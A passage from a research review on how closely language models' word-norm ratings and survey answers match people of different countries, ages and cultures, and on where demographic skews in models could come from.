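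The Colombian figure looks less unusual next to the human baseline. The largest Spanish norm correlated .87 with the Colombian ratings, so GPT-4o's correlation was .06 lower than the Spanish students'. The gap was about the same for children's valence ratings.

The calculation used for the children's ratings works here as well. If GPT-4o's ratings were just Spanish adults' ratings plus unrelated errors, its correlation with the Colombians should be about

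.83 × .87 = .72,

or .90 × .87 = .78 if GPT-4o agrees with Spaniards on these words as closely as it does on the list by Guasch and colleagues. Noise in the Spanish norm makes both figures slightly too low, but the actual correlation of .81 is higher than either. There is no sign that GPT-4o misses something about the Colombians' ratings that Spaniards' ratings capture.

Argentina allows a fairer comparison. Sarli and Justel's Argentinian norm and the Spanish norm by Redondo and colleagues both use words adapted from the same English list, and they share 844 words. With mostly the same words, GPT-4o's valence ratings correlated almost equally with the Argentinian norm (.91) and the Spanish one (.92), and its arousal ratings correlated .76 with both.

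GPT-4o's concreteness ratings agreed more closely with the Argentinian ratings than with those of any Spanish sample, as Martínez and colleagues point out. The three Spanish concreteness norms correlated only .71 to .77 with the Argentinian one, less than GPT-4o's ratings did. These figures are based on different sets of words, so they are not good evidence that GPT-4o rates concreteness like an Argentinian. But a researcher who looked only at concreteness could have concluded that the model agrees most with participants outside Europe.

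This evidence gives very little support for a general statement about participants outside Europe. It covers one model, one language and two countries. Agreement was slightly lower with participants from one country, on a single property, and about equal or higher with those from the other on most properties. Neither sample provides evidence about Africa or Asia, where most people outside Europe live.

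### Cultural distance from the United States

Psychologists have long had a similar problem, because they study mostly people from Western, Educated, Industrialized, Rich and Democratic societies and then draw conclusions about humans in general. Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan drew attention to this problem in 2010 with the acronym WEIRD. People in WEIRD societies tend to be more individualistic, more trusting of strangers and less deferential to authority than people elsewhere.

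In *Which Humans?*, Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023) argued that researchers were wrong to describe language models as "human-like". The team gave an OpenAI GPT model the World Values Survey questions and compared its answers with those from 65 nations. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question, roughly the size of a national sample, and kept 262 variables for analysis.

In the main analysis, the team first correlated people's average answers in each country with the model's across all the variables. They then correlated this measure of agreement with each country's cultural distance from the United States, which other researchers had already estimated for 49 of the nations. The correlation was −.70, so the model's answers matched people's less closely in countries that were culturally further from the United States. Distance accounted for about half of the variation in agreement between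 countries (.70² = .49).

The −.70 measures how agreement changes from country to country, not how high it was in any country. When the team condensed the answers into fewer dimensions, the model was an outlier on two of them, resembling none of the national samples.

A separate analysis grouped countries by the similarity of their answers. The model was closest to the United States and Uruguay, followed by a cluster of Canada, Northern Ireland, New Zealand, Great Britain, Australia, Andorra, Germany and the Netherlands. It was furthest from countries such as Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan. Half of the ten closest populations are therefore outside Europe, including Uruguay, a Spanish-speaking neighbour of Argentina. Within Europe, models agreed considerably more with Swedes than with Bulgarians in the survey that Wightman and colleagues used.

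It's less clear that culture explains the agreement. Agreement correlated even more strongly with the Human Development Index, a United Nations measure of living standards, and with income per person (.85 for each). It also correlated .69 with the share of people who use the internet. These traits tend to go together, so the analysis can't show which of them is responsible.

Part of the pattern could also come from a wider spread of average answers in more developed societies, like the one Eriksson and colleagues found in their study of everyday norms. Atari and colleagues' result held when they used rank correlations and when they accounted for geography, but neither check would detect a difference in spread.

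Two smaller tests in the same paper resemble norming studies more closely than questions about politics or religion do. In one, the model chose the two most closely related words in each of 20 sets of three. For "shampoo", "hair" and "beard", someone can pair hair with beard, because both belong to the same category, or with shampoo, because people use it on hair. People in WEIRD societies choose the category pair more often. Atari and colleagues compared the model with 31 human populations, and its choices were closest to those of people from the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland. Most of the human data came from visitors to a research website, who may not be typical of their countries.

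In the other test, the team asked the model to list ten ways "an average person" might describe themselves. It listed mostly personal characteristics, such as being athletic or hard-working. People in less WEIRD societies more often mention family ties and social roles. This is relevant to the Spanish word study because its valence prompt was about how an expression makes "a person" feel. Such a prompt names no country, but it can still produce answers that fit some countries better than others.

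Neither test measures valence or concreteness, though, and people who disagree about whether hair goes with shampoo could still agree that "heaven" is a pleasant word.

### Estimates of moral values in 48 countries

*Which Humans?* tested the model's default answers. Aliah Zewail, Alexandra Figueroa, Jesse Graham and Mohammad Atari later asked models to estimate how people in a named country would answer. Their paper, *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2026), compared these estimates with survey answers from 48 countries.

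*Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026) describes a survey in which 90,802 participants rated statements about six moral values on a scale from 1 to 5: care, equality, proportionality (fair rewards for merit), loyalty, authority and purity. The researchers weighted the answers to match each country's population by age and sex. They then prompted several versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o to estimate how the average person in each country would answer, ten times per question, and ran similar tests with Meta's Llama and Google's Gemini Pro.

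To measure the overall error for a country, the team treated the six averages as a point in six-dimensional space and calculated the distance between the model's point and the people's:

distance = √[(*m*₁ − *h*₁)² + (*m*₂ − *h*₂)² + … + (*m*₆ − *h*₆)²]

Here *m* is the model's estimate for a value and *h* is the human average. If a model's estimates for all six values are half a point too low, the distance is √(6 × .25) = 1.22.

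The distances were largest for countries in the Middle East and Sub-Saharan Africa. The models tended to overestimate moral concern in Western countries, such as the United States, Canada and Australia, and to underestimate it in countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. They underestimated how much people in most countries value equality and purity, but overestimated how much people in Western countries value care and authority. *Do AI Systems Accurately Estimate Moral Diversity Around the Globe?* (Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues, 2026), a conference summary of the work, singles out the Middle East as a region whose values models stereotype inaccurately.

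The team also checked whether the language of the survey and prompts could explain the pattern. They recruited another 4,666 participants in nine countries where English is not the main language, translated the survey into languages including Arabic, Spanish and Urdu, and prompted the models in the same languages. The models still underestimated the moral values of non-Western populations. The team saw the same pattern when they repeated the test with a different theory of morality, using data from 63 countries in 29 languages.

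This is much stronger evidence of a regional difference than the Spanish word study, because it covers many countries and the pattern held up in new data. But a model's ratings can differ greatly from people's because they are too high or too low overall, as well as because the model misjudges what people value most. If people in some countries choose higher numbers on any rating scale, a model that doesn't adjust for this will seem to underestimate their moral concern. The survey was also online, so its participants may be better educated and more connected to the rest of the world than most people in their countries.

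Zewail concludes in UMass Amherst's *Aliah Zewail Leads New Research on Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* that social scientists should not replace human participants with language models. The more specific concern for word norms is that naming the country in the prompt did not make the models accurate about it. But the study did not test default answers, so it can't show how far ordinary simulated norms are from those of people in Nigeria or Morocco.

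### Prompt language, country and language skill

The language of the prompt, the country of the raters and the model's skill in the language can each affect how closely a model's judgments match those of human raters. A researcher who prompts a model in Arabic to get norms for Egyptian readers therefore needs to test separately whether the model's answers in Arabic reflect the people who speak it, and whether a model that handles Arabic well also represents its speakers well.

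| Possible influence | What to compare | What to keep the same |
|---|---|---|
| Country of the raters | The model's agreement with Colombians and with Spaniards | The words, the prompt and the model |
| Language of the prompt | Answers to an Arabic and an English prompt, each against Egyptians' ratings | The questions, the raters and the model |
| Skill in the language | Models that are better and worse at Danish, each against Danes' ratings | The questions, the raters and the Danish prompt |

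Many studies change more than one of these at once. If a model agrees less with Pakistanis when prompted in Urdu than with Britons when prompted in English, the cause could be a difference in values, the model's weaker Urdu, or both.

In *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini in the languages that the World Values Survey and its European counterpart had used in each country. The model rated how justifiable 13 actions are, such as cheating on taxes, divorce and political violence, on a scale from 1 to 10. They collected ten answers per question in each language and averaged them. For countries with several survey languages, they weighted the averages by the share of questionnaires in each language. Switzerland's score, for example, was weighted 70% German, 25% French and 5% Italian.

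The language of the prompt clearly changed the model's answers, but they still agreed most with those of people in English-speaking and Western European countries. On homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia and casual sex, the model's answers in all languages clustered in the range typical of WEIRD countries, while people's answers varied much more. The model's answers were against cheating on taxes and taking bribes in almost every language, and more strongly so than people's answers generally were. People in nearly all countries condemned political violence, whereas the model's answers about it varied widely between languages.

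The design also shows why language can't stand in for country. All the questionnaires in Colombia and Argentina were in Spanish, so the model's answers for the two countries were identical. Any difference in its agreement with them therefore comes from the people. One set of answers can't match both populations where they disagree, even if the model's Spanish improves.

Vicario and colleagues found that a gap remains when models are prompted in the local language. They did not test whether the local language narrows it, because they did not compare the answers with answers to English prompts for the same countries. The figures for single countries are also imprecise, because they rest on at most 13 questions. A correlation of .70 across 13 questions has a 95% confidence interval from about .24 to .90, so the broad pattern across countries is more trustworthy than any one country's score.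 Newer models may also respond differently to a change of language.

Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, measured language skill separately. They compared models from three families, Google's Gemma, the Allen Institute's OLMo and OpenAI's GPT series, in English, Danish, Dutch and Portuguese. Each model's skill score came from standard language tests. To measure the values each model expressed, the team prompted it to imagine surveying ten random people about a topic and write down their responses. Seven responses in favour, one against and two unclear gave a score of 7/8, or .875. The team then correlated these scores across topics with the share of real people in favour.

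The prompt named no country, and the team used its language as a rough sign of where a user came from. This works fairly well for Danish and Dutch, because most speakers of each live in one country. Portuguese is more ambiguous, because people in Portugal and Brazil have noticeably different values.

For the Gemma models, better language skill was associated with closer agreement with speakers' judgments in all four languages, but the OpenAI and OLMo models did not show this consistently. The analysis took into account how consistent each model's answers were. Fluency in a language is therefore a poor guide to whether a model shares its speakers' judgments.

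In the Spanish word study, the lower correlation with the Colombians probably wasn't due to a lack of skill in Spanish. Martínez and colleagues cite demanding vocabulary tests on which GPT-4 scored 95 to 99% in Spanish and 100% in English. They also tested whether English influenced GPT-4o's familiarity ratings of Spanish words. If it did, the model should give higher ratings to words that look the same in both languages, such as "banal". It rated 201 such words about the same as similar Spanish words with no English lookalike. It gave slightly higher ratings to 217 "false friends" such as "injuria", which means insult, not injury, but people in Spain who know English might do the same. With the same prompt, the model's ratings also correlated .91 with those of the Argentinians.

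Using a model from another part of the world may not help much either. *Faithful or evasive?*, a study of Chinese and American models, cites research in which models' values depended more on how developers had trained them to behave than on the developer's country. *Can large language models predict public perceptions of support for climate action*, which covers 125 countries, found that the Chinese model DeepSeek produced a similar pattern of results to four other models. This comparison includes only one non-Western model, and all the prompts were in English.

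### Norming studies in other languages

Studies of moral and political values are a demanding test, because people in different countries probably disagree more about these values than about how concrete a word like "bicycle" is. Norming studies in several languages would be more direct evidence, but few compare models with people outside Europe and the United States.

In *Cross-Language Typicality Effects in a Multilingual Large Language Model*, Gupta, Haarer and colleagues studied typicality, or how good an example of a category something is. Most people consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin. The team used human norms from the United States, France, Germany, Spain and Portugal for eight categories, including fruits, sports and professions. In those norms, an item is more typical if more people name it when asked for members of the category. The team then prompted GPT-4o-mini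 to rate the same items in each country's language, answering as a 35-year-old living there.

| Language and country | Average rank correlation between model and people |
|---|---|
| French (France) | .74 |
| English (United States) | .69 |
| German (Germany) | .46 |
| Spanish (Spain) | .44 |
| Portuguese (Portugal) | .17 |

Agreement varied far more between these European countries than between Spain and Colombia in the word study, but differences between the human studies could explain much of this. The Portuguese norms came from children, some as young as 3, and the German norms came from only 20 people, who had no time limit. The correlations alone don't show that the model represents French people well and Germans badly, because the German norms may be noisier.

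Another result suggests an American skew, but it compares correlations based on different sets of items. When Gupta and colleagues prompted the model in Spanish or German, its ratings correlated above .58 with the American norms, more than with the Spanish (.44) or German (.46) ones. Comparisons between languages used only the 6 to 15 items per category that appeared in all five norms, while comparisons within a language used every item, typically about 49. The model may have done better on the shared items because they are common and easy to judge. A fair comparison would limit the Spanish and German correlations to the shared items too.

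Peng, Hsu and colleagues (2025) collected Chinese norms for 535 words that already had English ratings (*Multilingual prediction of semantic norms with language models*). Between 30 and 35 native speakers rated each word from 0 to 6 on 68 features, such as colour, sound and pleasantness. The team tried to keep the meanings the same, for example by translating "football" as American football and replacing "banjo" with "erhu", a Chinese string instrument.

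The English and Chinese ratings correlated .60 on average across the 59 features the team compared. The correlation was above .75 for shape, colour and pleasantness, but close to zero for how strongly people associate a word with surprise. These figures are a useful human baseline, because a model that reproduced English speakers' ratings perfectly would also match Chinese speakers' ratings fairly well on pleasantness, which is close to valence, but hardly at all on surprise. Noise and imperfect translation lower all these correlations, so they don't measure cultural differences alone.

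Peng and colleagues prompted GPT-4o in English and Chinese and report moderate to high correlations with human ratings, so simulated norms can be useful outside European languages. But the Chinese prompts included example words and explanations translated from English, which could have shifted the model's ratings towards English speakers' judgments.

The two sets of norms would also allow a better test of whether GPT-4o's ratings are closer to those of English speakers. A researcher could correlate its ratings from the Chinese prompt with the Chinese and the English averages for the same words, and correct both correlations for reliability. Features on which the two groups reliably disagree would be the most informative, because a model can't match both. Repeating this with the English prompt would show whether the prompt's language moves the ratings towards those of its speakers.

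## Where a demographic skew could come from

Some of the gaps in agreement between groups, such as those by ethnicity and country, seem too large to be noise alone. A model could pick up a skew like this from the text it learns from, from the human feedback that shapes its answers, or from published norms that end up in its training data. The skew could also lie in the human ratings that researchers use for comparison. Each explanation makes a different prediction.

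| Possible source | What we would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Training text | The skew is already there before any human feedback, and feedback doesn't remove it |
| Human feedback | The skew appears or changes after feedback, towards people like those who gave it |
| Published norms in the training data | The model matches published ratings better than new ratings from the same kind of people |
| The people in norming studies | The model looks accurate in general because researchers have tested it against few kinds of people |

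### The text that models learn from

Language models first learn to predict text in a stage called pretraining. Trott writes that most of this text is written English from a "relatively biased subset of English speakers". The text also leaves out much of the variation in spoken language. Conde and colleagues add that developers sometimes use automatic translation to produce more text in other languages. Some of what a model learns about Spanish words may therefore come from texts that English speakers wrote, though their guide doesn't test whether this affects ratings.

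The ages of the people who write web pages are mostly unknown, because the pages rarely record them. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), which Trott cites, Bender, Gebru and colleagues give indirect evidence. OpenAI chose the web pages for GPT-2, an early model, from links that Reddit users had shared, and in a 2016 survey 64% of American Reddit users were aged 18 to 29. The survey describes the people who shared links, who may differ from the people who wrote the pages.

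Children write very little of this text, and even the text written for them is scarce. In the German study of valence, the collection of adult texts was about 11,000 times as large as that of children's texts. Adults also write most children's books. So we would expect a model to rate words roughly as adults do, including where adults and children disagree. GPT-4o's valence ratings of Spanish words fit this expectation, differing from children's ratings in much the same way as adults' ratings did.

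Adult feedback or adult norms could produce the same match, so it is not proof. The German study can't settle the question either, because its two collections differed so much in size. Schäfer and colleagues suggest that a lack of training text from some groups could explain why models are further from those groups' ratings, but they did not test this.

### How much of pretraining survives later training

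After pretraining, developers usually train a model on human preferences. People compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. A second model, called a reward model, learns to predict these choices and gives each answer a score. The developers then adjust the language model to produce higher-scoring answers without moving too far from what it learned in pretraining.

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the formula for the ideal result:

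new probability = old probability × *e*^(*β* × reward) / *Z*

Here *β* sets how strongly the reward counts, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. The final rating depends on both pretraining and feedback. Suppose a model rates a word 4 with a probability of .6 and 6 with a probability of .3, so 6 is half as likely as 4. If *β* is 1 and the reward for 6 is one point higher, 6 becomes .5 × 2.72 = 1.36 times as likely as 4. If the reward is only half a point higher, 6 becomes .5 × 1.65 = .82 times as likely, so 4 remains the more likely rating.

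Pretraining can also affect the reward, because developers usually build reward models from language models. Christian and colleagues tested this with ten leading reward models built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. They had each reward model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They used 54 versions of the question, half about the worst thing ever.

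To compare the scores, the team used a published list of words that experts had sorted into two categories. "Agency" covers individual achievement, with words such as "success" and "skills", while "communion" covers relationships, with words such as "love" and "friends". For positive questions, the Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based ones did, and communion words lower. The differences were medium-sized, at about 0.4 standard deviations. In one pair of models that the same developer trained on the same preference data, the Llama-based model scored versions of "Freedom" highest, and the Gemma-based model scored versions of "Love" highest.

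The team found the same difference in small Gemma and Llama models that had only been pretrained. They then trained reward models from both families with identical settings and varied the source and amount of preference data. The difference between the families persisted, and the team described it as "surprisingly durable".

This is good causal evidence that differences from pretraining can survive training on human preferences. The task also resembles a norming study, since the models scored single words. But Gemma and Llama differ in more than their training text, so the text may not explain the whole difference. The study measured values, not resemblance to people of a certain age or country. It makes a skew from training text more plausible, but doesn't show that the age or region of the people who wrote the text causes one.

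### The people who give feedback

Casola and colleagues suggest that human feedback may explain their irony result. They cite OpenAI's 2022 report on InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, which describes the people who labelled its training data as "quite young (75% less than 35 years old)".

That figure comes from a voluntary survey with only 19 respondents. The same survey makes feedback a poor explanation for a skew towards Western countries. Of those who gave a nationality, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and the only European nationality was Albanian, at 5%. If a model adopted its labellers' judgments, it should resemble people in Manila or Dhaka more than people in Stockholm. The labellers also followed OpenAI's instructions, so their choices reflected more than their own taste.

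OpenAI has disclosed less about later models. Trott notes that the details of GPT-4's feedback are not fully public, so outsiders cannot compare its labellers with the people its answers resemble. Some developers also use feedback from other AI models, which makes the link to any group of people even less direct.

#### Before and after the feedback

Comparing models before and after this training is more informative. Occhipinti and colleagues found that base models were generally closest to the oldest raters, while most instruction-trained models were closest to the youngest. The instruction-trained models also scored .077 higher overall when the prompt named no group. The training therefore changed which age group was closest and also improved agreement overall.

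This is the best evidence that training after pretraining affects age differences, and the direction of the change is consistent with young labellers. However, instruction training usually includes example answers as well as preferences, and it makes models much better at following a rating scale. Any of these could have changed the order of the age groups. To isolate the effect of the labellers' age, a study would have to vary only their age.

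Santurkar and colleagues also used opinion polls to show that OpenAI's models moved closer to the views of liberal, well-educated and wealthier Americans after training on human feedback. If reward models generally caused this shift, they should give higher scores to those groups' answers.

*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) tested seven open reward models on 493 poll questions of the same kind. It converted each model's scores for the answer options into probabilities and compared these with the answers of 60 groups of Americans. By contrast, these models were closest to people from the South with less formal education, and relatively close to people with incomes below $30,000.

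The order of the groups was fairly similar across reward models, with an average rank correlation of .67. For the four age groups it was .80, the same as between two orders that differ only by a swap of two neighbouring groups. It was lower for education (.42) and ethnicity (.30), so the order of those groups varied more between models.

These results don't necessarily contradict the earlier ones, because Elle did not test OpenAI's reward models. The method may also have affected the results, because a reward model that gives all the options similar scores will have almost evenly spread probabilities, which favours groups with divided opinions. Still, the results are evidence against the idea that preference training always favours educated people.

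*The Ghost Annotator* (2026) also fits poorly with a simple explanation based on young labellers. It compared models' content moderation judgments with those of ten groups, defined by gender, age and region, and counted how many people in each group were among the quarter of annotators nearest to the model. With model profiles from three of its four datasets, models were consistently furthest from men aged 18 to 30 in Sub-Saharan Africa and nearest to women aged 30 to 50 in Oceania. With profiles from the fourth, the nearest groups varied by model. The Sub-Saharan African and Oceanian groups differ in gender and age as well as region, so the result can't isolate the effect of age.

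### Published norms in the training data

Many norms are freely available online, so a model may have been trained on the ratings that researchers later use to test it, a problem called data contamination. This could also create a demographic skew, because a model that partly reproduces published norms will repeat the judgments of the students and crowd workers who supplied them. Children's norms are online too, but there are far fewer of them.

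Models do learn other psychological materials this way. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) tested 21 models on four widely used questionnaires and found that they could recall the questions, apply the scoring rules and adjust their answers to reach a target score. But a well-known questionnaire is much easier to memorise than thousands of average ratings that may appear in only a few files.

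A model that had memorised published ratings would match them more closely than it matched new ratings of the same words by the same kind of people. Suppose two such panels each produce ratings with a reliability of .80, and only one panel's ratings are online. A model whose output matched the true averages, but which was trained on neither set, would correlate .89 with both. A model that reproduced the published ratings would correlate 1.00 with those and only .80 with the unpublished ones, because it would also copy the published panel's noise. Researchers could run this test by collecting new ratings for words that already have norms.

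Trott ran a similar test on iconicity, using norms published after GPT-4's training. GPT-4's ratings correlated .63 with these new norms, but only .53 and .58 with two older sets of ratings. If GPT-4 had been reciting the older ratings, it should have correlated more strongly with those, unless the new norms were much more reliable. Whether a word appeared in older iconicity datasets also did not explain GPT-4's agreement with people. A method for detecting memorised data found no sign of contamination either, though Conde and colleagues warn that such methods can miss it.

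Mangiaterra and colleagues note that 364 of their 687 metaphors were not online before the models' training data ended in October 2023. They don't compare these metaphors directly with the rest, but their published results allow a rough check. The table shows how well GPT-4o's familiarity ratings matched people's.

| Type of metaphor | Language | Online before October 2023 | Correlation with human ratings |
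|---|---|---|---|
| Motion | English | Yes | .71 |
| Sound | English | Yes | .56 |
| Mental traits | Italian | No | .77 |
| Physical traits | Italian | No | .60 |
| Objects | Italian | No | .71 |
| Body parts | Italian | No | .65 |

GPT-4o did at least as well on the items that were not online. Its correlation for imageability was also higher for Italian metaphors that were not online (.65) than for English ones that were (.37). These comparisons mix language with online availability, and each row in the table covers only 32 to 62 metaphors, but they provide no evidence that GPT-4o relied on memorised ratings.

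GPT-3.5-turbo's familiarity correlations were .61 and .67 for the two English sets, but between −.16 and .29 for the four Italian ones. Weak Italian is a likelier reason for this gap than memorization of online data, because the model also reached a correlation of .69 for the comprehensibility of English metaphors that were not online.

Clark and colleagues found that, without further training, a model's estimates of how memorable words and sentences are did not correlate with human norms, so a model evidently can't accurately rate every property that researchers have measured. After further training on a few hundred human examples, its estimates generally matched people's. Deliberate training on a small set of norms can therefore change a model's other ratings, but none of these tests found the same effect from norms that merely happened to be in an enormous collection of text.

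Conde and colleagues recommend that researchers check by searching the training data of fully open models, collecting their own ratings, or using norms published after a model's training data ends. For a commercial model, the last option depends on the company reporting that date accurately.

### The people who take part in norming studies

Young adults supply many of the norms, including those in the metaphor study, so researchers would mostly compare a model with young adults even if it had no special resemblance to them. The large English norms came mainly from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. The sample sizes in the table come from Kriegmair and Wulff, the Spanish children's study, and *CzeLex*, a set of Czech norms that lists studies in other languages.

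| Norms | Items | Raters |
|---|---|---|
| English valence and arousal | 13,915 | 1,827 US crowd workers |
| English concreteness | 39,954 | About 4,000, from Mechanical Turk |
| Chinese valence (simplified characters) | 11,310 | 1,444 |
| Croatian concreteness | 6,000 | 3,630 |
| Arabic concreteness | 2,467 | 803 |
| Dutch concreteness | 30,000 | 75 |
| Spanish valence and arousal, children | 1,406 | 1,276 |

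A set of norms can cover many words but draw on a narrow sample of people. For the Dutch norms, each of the 75 raters would have judged 4,000 words on average even if each word got only ten ratings, so a few people's habits could affect thousands of norms. Trott writes that it is unclear how well the samples behind English norms represent English speakers in general.

These samples can hide a skew, though they can't change what a model has already learned. If researchers test a model only against students, a correlation of .85 doesn't show how well it matches retired people.

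They can also influence which simulated norms researchers publish. Conde and colleagues advise choosing between models and prompts by comparing their output with human ratings. This is sensible, but if the ratings come from students, the comparison favours the model and prompt that best match students. A prompt that fitted older adults better could be rejected without anyone noticing. No study of word norms has yet tested how much difference this makes, although a test would only require choosing prompts separately for each group and comparing the ones selected.

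#### Why children rarely take part

Online platforms are the cheapest way to collect ratings, and both Prolific and Mechanical Turk accept only adults. Researchers who want children's ratings usually have to recruit through schools and get parents' permission. Children who are still learning to read may need help with the words or the instructions, and they tire sooner. The seven-year-olds in the Spanish study gave about 210 ratings an hour, roughly a fifth of an adult's pace.

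This makes large norms from children hard to collect. Getting 25 ratings from one age group for each of the 13,915 words in the English valence norms would take about 348,000 ratings per property. If each child rated about 140 words, as in the Spanish study, researchers would need almost 2,500 children of that age. Young children also wouldn't know many of the words. The Spanish list contains only words that people learn early, so even the best children's norms cover a small and fairly simple vocabulary.

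### Which explanations have causal evidence

The causal evidence is strongest for pretraining, because Christian and colleagues found differences between model families even with the same preference data. But they did not link those differences to any group of people. Comparisons of base and instruction-trained models suggest that later training can change which age group a model resembles, but they don't show that the labellers' age is the reason. The 75% figure for InstructGPT fits the age pattern without showing a cause, and the labellers' nationalities don't match the regional results at all.

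Researchers have shown that deliberately training a model on human ratings from published norms changes its answers, but in the available tests they have found no sign that accidental contamination explains models' agreement with people. Who is in the norming samples certainly limits what researchers can detect. It may also affect which prompts they choose, but no one has tested this.

An experiment could separate the labellers' influence from that of pretraining by reversing Christian and colleagues' design. Elle's study used PRISM, which contains 27,172 conversations in which people gave feedback on language models, along with their self-reported age, education and region. Researchers could train two reward models from the same base model, one on feedback from people under 35 and one on an equal amount from people over 55, and use each to train a copy of the same language model. If each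 copy's word ratings were closer to those of new raters from its own age group than to those from the other, the labellers' age would be a cause. If both copies' ratings resembled those of the same age group, pretraining would be the more likely source.

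## Asking a model to answer as a child or as a member of another group

Researchers rarely control how a company trains its model, but they can try to make the finished model answer like a particular group. They can name the group in the prompt, show the model examples of the group's answers, or train the model further on the group's text or ratings. Naming the group is the easiest method, but it often does not make the answers more accurate. Data from the group seem to help more, at least with adults. Researchers do not yet appear to know whether any of these methods can produce children's ratings of words.

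### Personas, examples and further training

In a persona prompt, the researcher tells the model who to answer as. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) compares several ways to do this, including a name ("Ms. Gonzalez"), a short description ("Hispanic woman") and a made-up interview in which the person states their race. For a norming study, a researcher might put "You are a seven-year-old girl from Madrid" before the usual instructions. None of these prompts describes how the group answers, so the model must rely on what it learned about that group in training.

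A researcher can add some of that information by including a few items in the prompt with the group's own answers, then asking about a new item. Seven-year-olds' low arousal ratings for "fail" would be more useful examples than their pleasant ratings for "grandmother", which don't show how they differ from adults.

Further training, or fine-tuning, changes the model itself so that the group's answers become more probable. It can use hundreds or thousands of answers, far more than researchers usually put in a prompt. In *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data*, a review of simulated surveys, Hou and Wang (2026) describe work by Suh and colleagues in which training on different groups' survey answers improved predictions of how those groups' answers are distributed. They add that a fair test should compare the trained model with simpler methods that use the same data.

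Researchers can also correct a model's output without changing the model. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) asks models for the full distribution of answers to a question and uses human data to bring that distribution closer to people's real answers.

It is harder to train a model on text from children than on text from most adults, because a model trained on children's books might mainly learn how adults write for children.

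### Simulated annotators of irony

MultiPICo, the irony collection behind the claim about young participants, also includes a test of personas and examples. Casola and colleagues used PolyLM, an open multilingual model with 13 billion parameters, instead of the GPT-3.5 model from their age comparison. For each trait, such as being female, over 41 or Mexican, they took the majority label among annotators with that trait and set aside 20% of the exchanges for testing. They then compared three prompts:

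- The default prompt only asked whether the reply was ironic.
- The persona prompt first told the model that it was a person with the trait.
- The prompt with examples showed six exchanges and the group's labels for them, three ironic and three not. The team chose exchanges on which the group mostly agreed and differed most from everyone else.

The table gives the F1 scores for the two age groups. It leaves out Italian and Portuguese, which had only one older annotator each, and Arabic, in which PolyLM scored zero for these groups with every prompt. Hindi is missing because PolyLM does not support it.

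| Language | Annotators | Default | Persona | Six examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Under 42 | .410 | .435 | .408 |
| English | 42 or over | .378 | .354 | .352 |
| Spanish | Under 42 | .448 | .449 | .458 |
| Spanish | 42 or over | .519 | .517 | .544 |
| German | Under 42 | .379 | .393 | .432 |
| German | 42 or over | .417 | .432 | .441 |
| French | Under 42 | 0 | 0 | .386 |
| French | 42 or over | 0 | 0 | .453 |
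| Dutch | Under 42 | .339 | .339 | .368 |
| Dutch | 42 or over | .389 | .389 | .420 |

In English, the default prompt gave the best score for 9 of the 17 groups tested, the persona for the other 8, and the examples for none. The persona beat the default prompt for 14 of 15 groups in German and 10 of 17 in Spanish.

Casola and colleagues write that examples were "consistently superior" to personas in Spanish and German. This is nearly true of German, but in Spanish, examples did better for only 10 of the 16 groups that had scores for both methods. For Spanish-speaking women, the score was .513 with the persona and .368 with examples.

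Even the improvements do not show that the model learned a group's sense of irony. In French, PolyLM almost never answered "ironic" until it was given examples. The examples probably made it more likely to answer "ironic", and examples from any group might have had the same effect. In Italian, every group's score was the same to three decimal places with the persona as without it, so the persona apparently had almost no effect on the answers.

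A better test would show the model examples labeled by a different group. If older annotators' labels improved the model's agreement with younger annotators as much as the younger annotators' own labels did, the model would have learned the task rather than the younger annotators' perspective.

PolyLM's default answers also had higher F1 scores against the older annotators in Spanish, German and Dutch, the opposite of what the claim about young participants would suggest. This isn't good evidence that PolyLM resembles older people, though, because F1 tends to be higher for a group that labels more replies as ironic.

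PolyLM was a weak model for this task, and newer models follow instructions much better. But the result was similar in the 2025 competition on the same collection, where examples of a person's earlier labels helped the winning system more than the person's age, gender and other traits did.

### Simulated adults in surveys

Ratto (2026), in *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, ran a much larger test of personas using ten high-quality surveys from the United States and Canada, with questions on health, employment, crime, politics, technology use, education and values. Three leading models answered as members of groups defined by sex, age, education, ethnicity, income or employment. Using the survey's average answer for every group would have been more accurate than using the models' answers.

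It is easy to see how a persona can lose to the average. Suppose 50% of all respondents agree with a statement, and 56% of retired people do. The average is wrong about retired people by 6 points. A persona does better only if its estimate is between 50% and 62%. In general, if a group really differs from the average by *d* points, an estimated difference *e* improves on the average only if

0 < *e* / *d* < 2.

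A persona estimate is therefore more accurate than the average only if it gets the direction of the difference right and exaggerates its size by less than a factor of two. An estimate of 65% for retired people correctly puts their agreement above the average, but it is less accurate than using the average.

The average answer across all respondents is a hard baseline for a model to beat because groups often differ little. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (2026) tested this baseline on 36 opinion questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey. For 20 demographic and political groups, the overall average estimated a group's answer as well as a survey of 36 people from that group would. A sample of that size has a standard error of about √(.25 / 36) = 8 percentage points on an evenly split yes-or-no question.

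Ratto's comparison also gives the average an advantage, because the average comes from real answers to the same question. A model can predict exactly how retired people differ from others and still do worse than the average if its estimate of how everyone answers is wrong. Ratto also found that the models rarely identified which groups differed most, which this advantage is less likely to explain. The models exaggerated the differences between groups on some topics and understated them on others, and different models sometimes misrepresented the same group in different ways on the same question.

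The models were less accurate for people with less education, low incomes or no work, and for ethnic minorities. These are often the groups researchers most want to simulate, because surveys have trouble reaching them. The models' answers also did not reflect differences in people's experiences, such as their access to services.

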